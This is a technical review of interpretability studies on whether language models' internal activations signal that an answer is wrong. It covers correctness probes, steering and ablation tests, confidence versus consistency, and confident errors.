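Code is a useful test because a program either passes or fails its tests. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (Miglani, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studied diffusion language models, which start from a masked text and fill it in over many passes instead of writing one token at a time. A signal that the program is wrong could therefore appear while the model can still change it.

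In six such models, probes distinguished passing from failing attempts at the same problem, with peak AUROCs from about 0.68 to 0.82. A probe on DiffuCoder-7B, one of the six, also worked on programs that differed by a single small edit, such as "<" changed to "<=" (0.67), so it was not just detecting style. The probes had no consistent advantage over the models' output probabilities. DiffuCoder's probe scored 0.842, while the model's output entropy scored 0.838. In Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes token by token, the probe scored 0.677 and log-probability scored 0.703.

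Steering DiffuCoder along the probe's direction did not produce better code:

| Steering | Programs that passed | Passed in a second test of 30 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.3% | 15 |
| Random directions | 42.9% | 14 or 15 |
| Towards passing | 38.8% | 14 |
| Towards failing | 29.8% | 5 |

The direction does affect the model's output, because pushing towards failure did far more harm than random vectors did. Some of that harm was general damage, since the number of programs that compiled fell from 26 to 16. Miglani and colleagues suggest that knowing only that a program is wrong is too coarse a signal to repair it. One program needs a different loop condition and another needs a missing line, and no single vector can supply both.

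*ChainSearch* (2026) reports that steering along correctness directions corrected some wrong answers but also made some right ones wrong, with no consistent gain in accuracy. Average accuracy alone would not show these changes. A model could therefore use a correctness signal even if amplifying the signal doesn't raise accuracy.

### When the right answer is present but loses

A model can also give a wrong answer while its activations contain the right one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) wrote prompts that set KEY1 to one word and KEY2 to another, with filler text in between, and then asked for KEY1. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B answered correctly 20% of the time. On the trials where it chose a wrong word from a list of about 50, a linear probe of the last layer recovered the right word 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for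 guessing.

This was the best of four settings. With 512 tokens of filler, the probe's accuracy was 39.0%. On a harder task, where the prompt gave one key several values in turn and asked for the first, it was 35.4% and 12.4%. The 2% baseline may also be too low. If a prompt contains only a few of the 50 words, a probe could beat 2% by detecting which words appear, without linking any of them to a key.

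Only the final matrix separates these activations from the output. It gave a wrong word the highest score, even though a probe with different weights could recover the right one. Karim and colleagues describe such information as "present but not used", but it may have raised the right word's logit by too little to make it the highest. Checking how often the right word came second would help to distinguish information that does not affect the output from information that affects it too weakly to change the top word.

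Patching suggests that, in three model families, attention components in late layers tended to restore the right word, while the feed-forward parts of those layers promoted the wrong one. The researchers also prevented most errors by repeating the correct key and word every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. The result shows that distance causes the failure, but it doesn't test whether the model could have used the copy of the answer that the probe found, because the repeats gave it new copies.

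### Failed interventions and unused signals

If an intervention on a feature has no effect, the model may still use that feature, because the intervention may have failed to remove it. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that deleting a probe's direction usually leaves the information in place. Jiang trained one small network to track whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, and a probe read the answer with 98.7% accuracy. After Jiang deleted that probe's direction, a new probe read the answer with 98.8% accuracy.

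Suppose an activation stores the same fact twice, as (1, 1) or (0, 0), and the probe relies on the first number. Deleting that number disables the probe but doesn't affect a later layer that reads the second number. The ablation test therefore finds no effect, even though the model depends on the fact. Lamsiyah and colleagues warned of such alternative routes, and *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that they often hide a feature's role when only that feature is ablated.

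Jiang then deleted directions one after another, as in amnesic probing. On two tasks, deleting one direction had lowered accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the larger set removed 78% to 98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and network, while deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%. In one run, no linear probe could find the answer after the deletions, but the network still solved the task. It may have stored the answer in a form that linear probes can't read.

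The same problem affects the truth probe in Gemma. Removing the probe's direction flipped 18.1% of answers, but other copies of the information may have remained, so that percentage doesn't measure how much Gemma relies on whether a statement is true.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, not far above the 66.7% that always guessing the more common kind would give. Liu tried 29 ways of steering the model away from these failures, but the model's accuracy stayed about the same.

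Erasing the direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, whereas random erasures raised it by 0.3 on average, so the earlier results do not establish that the model ignores the signal. Steering did change refusals, which makes a faulty implementation unlikely. Liu concludes that the direction overlaps with activity the model needs to answer the question, so steering along it also disturbs useful computation.

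### What a convincing test needs

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, judge an intervention by two measures. Completeness is how fully it changes the property it targets, and selectivity is how little it changes other properties. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", an edit should make the subject plural without affecting the information that "keys" is plural. Separately trained probes measure both, and reliability is their harmonic mean:

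reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 has a reliability of 0.64. In BERT, no method was reliable at every layer, and changing a property to another value worked much better than trying to erase it. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) has since applied the same measures to Llama 3 8B.

Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend comparison edits of matched size, and Han and colleagues a control intervention already known to work. A convincing test of whether a model uses a signal would add several checks to these:

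- **A prediction made in advance.** The researcher should state which answers will change and in which direction, then count changes both ways.
- **A new probe after the edit.** If it can still recover the information, a null result doesn't show that the model can do without it.
- **A test for collateral damage.** Elazar and colleagues gave the removed property back to the model and retrained its output layer, to see whether word prediction recovered.

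- **Valid answers.** In *Representation Without Control* (2026), strong steering made 106 of 216 responses to one set of prompts break the required format.
- **Other prompts.** *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) found that the effect of a steering vector depended on the format of the prompt it came from.

The third claim, that changing a signal changes the decision, holds for any signal that passes these checks. The fourth claim, that the model normally uses the signal to decide, also requires the effect to be large enough. Suppose the answer margins on two prompts differ by 2 logits, and swapping the signal between the prompts moves each margin by 0.1 logits. The signal then accounts for only about 5% of the difference, even if the swap works consistently.

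## Whether confidence tracks being right or being consistent

A signal that passes these checks still explains a decision only if researchers know what it measures. A confidence signal could track whether the answer is right, whether the model would give the same answer again, whether the question is easy, or whether the topic is familiar. These properties usually occur together, so a signal that tracks any one of them will predict correct answers fairly well.

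When a model is consistently wrong, a confidence signal that tracks consistency would be high and one that tracks correctness would be low. Suppose a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Offered Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth, it gives Sydney a probability of 0.97 and each of the other cities 0.01, so it will choose Sydney almost every time. Signals that track easiness or familiarity would also be high, because most other models would get the question right and Australia is a familiar topic.

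### Training models to predict their own accuracy

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, separated correctness from consistency with two measures. A model's accuracy on a question is the probability it gives to the correct option. Its output consistency is how concentrated its probabilities are over the M options:

consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

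H is the entropy of the probabilities. Consistency is 0 when the model divides its probability evenly and 1 when it puts everything on one option. In the Sydney example, accuracy is 0.01 and consistency is 0.88. If the 0.97 had gone to Canberra, accuracy would be 0.97 and consistency would still be 0.88. (The measure describes a single prompt, so a model with high consistency may still change its answer when someone rewords the question.)

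The researchers used ten open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.2 3B, and questions on general academic subjects (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedMCQA) and arithmetic. Two of the three question sets came in four-option and ten-option versions, making five datasets in total. Some categories, such as philosophy and ophthalmology, appeared only in the test questions. The researchers added a small set of trainable weights and a linear readout to each model, then trained both to predict the original model's accuracy from the question and its options. As with P(IK), this training changed the network, so the results show what a model can be trained to report about itself, not what could already be read from its original activations.

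Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy on the test categories, compared with 0.73 for the readout after training. Some of that difference may come from the change in format, since the untrained models had to write their confidence as a percentage.

Averaged over the ten models, the trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy on the academic and medical questions, by 0.12, and more strongly with accuracy on arithmetic, by 0.27. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation on medical questions was 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. On arithmetic, it was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency.

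On the medical questions, Qwen's trained confidence was high where its accuracy was close to 100%, but also on many questions where its accuracy was close to 0% because it consistently chose the same wrong option. Its confidence never fell below 25%, the accuracy expected from random guessing.

Any predictor that cannot distinguish wrong confident answers from right ones should behave like this. Suppose 100 questions have the probabilities of the Sydney example, and the favoured option is correct on 70 of them. Training penalised squared error, so the best single prediction for all 100 is their average accuracy, 0.68, which is far too high for the 30 questions where the favoured option is wrong. The models probably used consistency as the best available substitute for accuracy.

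### Which ability came first, and how far it reached

The models' confidence tracked consistency first. On the academic and medical datasets, its correlation with consistency peaked early in training and then stayed stable. Confidence came to track accuracy later, and only on the training questions, where it did so almost perfectly. On the test categories, it continued to track consistency. On arithmetic, confidence switched to tracking accuracy almost at once for both training and test questions. The arithmetic test category was multiplication by a one-digit number, which is similar to several of the training categories.

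When models were trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on all other subjects. Yax and colleagues also measured how much each test question differed in meaning from the nearest training questions. The more it differed, the closer confidence was to consistency rather than accuracy (a correlation of 0.49). However, 62% of the test questions were arithmetic, so this correlation may partly reflect a difference between arithmetic and other subjects.

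Yax and colleagues compare consistency tracking to first-person knowledge, because the model reads a property of its own state. They compare accuracy tracking to what an outside observer could learn from the model's results on a topic. When they moved the readout to the middle of the network, consistency tracking stayed about as strong, so it does not depend on reading the final logits. The advantage for accuracy on arithmetic fell from 0.27 to 0.02.

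The arithmetic result has another possible explanation. The retrained network was trained on more than 100,000 labelled calculations, so it may have become better at arithmetic and learned to check the original model's answer. Probing the retrained network for the correct option would test this.

### Truth or the model's own judgement

A probe trained on right and wrong answers may track the model's judgement of an answer instead of whether it is correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested this in four instruction-trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Each model answered mathematics problems and questions about film actors, with eight attempts at each. When a model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, Lu kept one of each and asked the model whether each was correct. Lu then discarded the pairs in which the model was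 unsure about either answer.

The informative cases are right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. A probe for correctness should score the rejected right answers higher. Lu built probes from correctness labels alone in one subject and tested them in the other. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the probes tended to score the endorsed wrong answers higher, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87 for that reversed order.

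Lu also computed separate directions for judgement and correctness. In the other subject, the judgement direction predicted the model's judgements with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.93. The correctness direction predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.17 to 0.44, worse than guessing, so it also tended to follow the judgement. This is possibly because a yes-or-no judgement hides differences in confidence. If the model is slightly more confident in endorsed answers that are right than in endorsed answers that are wrong, a direction computed from right and wrong answers will still reflect confidence.

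These figures show that a probe can transfer from mathematics to film trivia without tracking the truth. Lu deliberately chose unusual cases, so the figures do not measure how often correctness probes fail in ordinary use.

The model's judgement may in turn reflect how likely it is to keep an answer, as Kumaran found for stated confidence. When he predicted correctness from token probabilities and stated confidence together, token probabilities alone accounted for 42% to 87% of the explained variance, and the stated ratings typically added about 2%. When he predicted whether the model would later keep or withdraw its answer, the more predictive of the two stated ratings alone accounted for 16% to 64% of the explained variance.

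### Uncertainty features and incorrectness features

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, looked for signals of uncertainty and correctness among the features of sparse autoencoders. They sorted Llama 3.1 8B's and Gemma 2 9B's answers to MMLU questions as right or wrong, and as confident (the lowest quarter by entropy) or uncertain (the highest quarter).

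Comparing uncertain right answers with confident right ones holds correctness constant, so it isolates uncertainty. Comparing confident wrong answers with confident right ones isolates error. The researchers classified a feature by which comparisons it was more active in, then suppressed features by setting them to zero at the last token:

| Type of feature | More active in | Number in Llama | Number in Gemma | Effect of suppression in Llama |
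|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Uncertain right answers | 700 | 7,766 | The worst single feature cut accuracy by 10.2 points |
| Incorrectness | Confident wrong answers | 255 | 3,778 | 68% of the 137 tested had almost no effect |
| Mixed | Both | 102 | 934 | 55 selected features together raised accuracy by 1.1 points |

Patel and colleagues' description of uncertainty features as "functionally essential" fits only some of them. In Llama, the researchers could suppress 63 of the 160 features they tested without lowering accuracy, and suppressing all 63 at once changed accuracy very little.

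There is only weak evidence that the incorrectness features are an error signal that the model does not use. They barely predicted errors, and a classifier that used them performed close to chance. The researchers also ran thousands of statistical tests without correcting for chance findings. When they redefined confident and uncertain by splitting the questions at the median, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features kept their label, and most of the others became mixed. Suppressing features like these would have little effect even if the model used a real error signal somewhere else.

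Three mixed features at layer 18 of Llama predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787. If the model had answered only when a classifier using these features gave it at least a 60% chance of being right, its accuracy would have risen from 62% to 81%, but it would have answered only 53% of the questions. The entropy of the model's output predicted correctness slightly better (AUROC 0.805), so the three features may be measuring the same uncertainty at an earlier layer. It may also be unusual for so few features to predict correctness this well. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 Small, no single feature explained as much as 6% of the variance in correctness, while linear probes explained more than 35%.

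Suppressing the 55 mixed features made Llama much more confident, cutting the entropy of its answers by 75%, while its error rate fell only from 38% to 37%. The researchers conclude that these features harm the model's output, but suppressing them may mainly have hidden the model's uncertainty.

### Predicting success from the question alone

Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether activations predict success before a model has seen any options or written an answer. They recorded the activations of six open-weight models, of 7 to 70 billion parameters, at the last token of open-ended questions. Their probe was the average activation for questions the model went on to answer correctly minus the average for those it got wrong. They trained it on TriviaQA and tested it on other subjects. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the text of the questions,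 using an embedding from a separate model, and also asked each model to state its confidence. These are the ranges of AUROC across the six models:

| Test questions | Probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
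| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. On the next four subjects, the probe was nearly always better, so it relied on something more general than the wording of trivia questions. The two exceptions were Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic, where the model's stated confidence did better than the probe, and Qwen 2.5 7B on medals, where the text classifier did slightly better.

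The probe failed on word problems in every model. Probes trained on mathematics can predict success on it, so this failure to transfer does not show that the activations lack a signal. A model can recall a birth year in one step, but solving a word problem takes several steps, and the model can make a mistake at any of them. Cencerrado and colleagues also found that directions learned from the smaller datasets often transferred poorly, and suspect that some of these reflect cues specific to one dataset.

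Individual cases suggest that familiarity affects confidence. When Mistral 7B gave birth years, its highest-scoring correct answers included those for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. But its wrong answer for A. A. Milne, 1892 instead of 1882, also had a high score. "I don't know" replies mostly had low scores.

### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

A probe that reads only the question could succeed by detecting that the question is hard for anyone. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) compared difficulty for students with difficulty for the model on about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition, measuring the first from students' results. Probes of Qwen2.5-Math and GPT-OSS-20B predicted difficulty for students with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but predicted the model's own success rate with a correlation of only 0.40 to 0.64.

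Part of this gap comes from measurement. GPT-OSS-20B attempted each problem only five times, so its success rate could take six values. Qwen2.5-Math attempted each problem 50 times, and its gap was smaller but still clear. In GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with success fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as the researchers raised the amount of reasoning, probably because success then depended more on steps the model had not yet written.

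The probes for success still predicted the model's failures better than the students' results did, so they captured something about models, though that could be what is hard for language models in general.

Ashuach and colleagues separated general difficulty from self-knowledge by comparing two models' activations on questions that only one of the two answered correctly. A model's own activations predicted its correctness only slightly better than the other model's did, and only on factual questions. In the larger Qwen3-32B, the advantage was about 0.02 in AUROC on two factual datasets and zero on a third. They also reduced questions to their names and nouns, which alone accounted for a substantial part of the predictive performance on factual questions. A question-only probe therefore probably detects mostly shared difficulty and familiarity with the topic, plus a small signal specific to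 the model.

### What this means for confident errors

People most want an explanation when a model has stated something false with confidence. A high AUROC is weak evidence that a signal can detect these errors. Suppose a model gives 100 right answers, all with high confidence, and 80 wrong answers, 20 with high confidence and 60 with low. A signal that only distinguishes high from low confidence has an AUROC of 0.875, yet it cannot separate any of the 20 confident errors from the right answers. Researchers should therefore report how well a signal separates right from wrong answers among the confident ones alone.

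Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, came close to this test with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They divided wrong answers by how much they depended on the name in the question, which they measured by stopping later tokens from attending to the name and recording how much the output probabilities changed. "Chicago" as Barack Obama's birthplace is a wrong answer that depends strongly on the name. Obama has strong links to Chicago, and the same association gives the right answer when the question is where he studied.

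In Llama, detection methods distinguished these association-driven errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for errors that depended little on the name. After the researchers trained the model to decline questions, it refused 82% of those behind the errors that depended little on the name, but only 33% of those behind the association-driven errors.

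Cheang and colleagues defined both association-driven errors and correct answers as depending heavily on the name, which explains some of the similarity between them. They also did not select errors by confidence. But the result fits what Yax and colleagues found on medical questions. If a false association produces nearly the same activations as a true one, a probe will have little to distinguish them by. A confidence signal may then explain why the model answered instead of declining, but not why the answer was wrong. To explain the error, researchers would have to trace the association itself, as Lindsey and colleagues did for a paper that Claude wrongly credited to Karpathy.

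Confident errors can sometimes be detected. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that probes trained to find the correct option were more accurate than the models' own answers. The arithmetic readouts of Yax and colleagues also gave low scores to calculations that a model reliably got wrong. In both studies, the training questions had known answers and closely resembled the test questions. A developer with such questions can learn where a model tends to be confidently wrong, but this information describes the model's past results, and the model may not use it when deciding.
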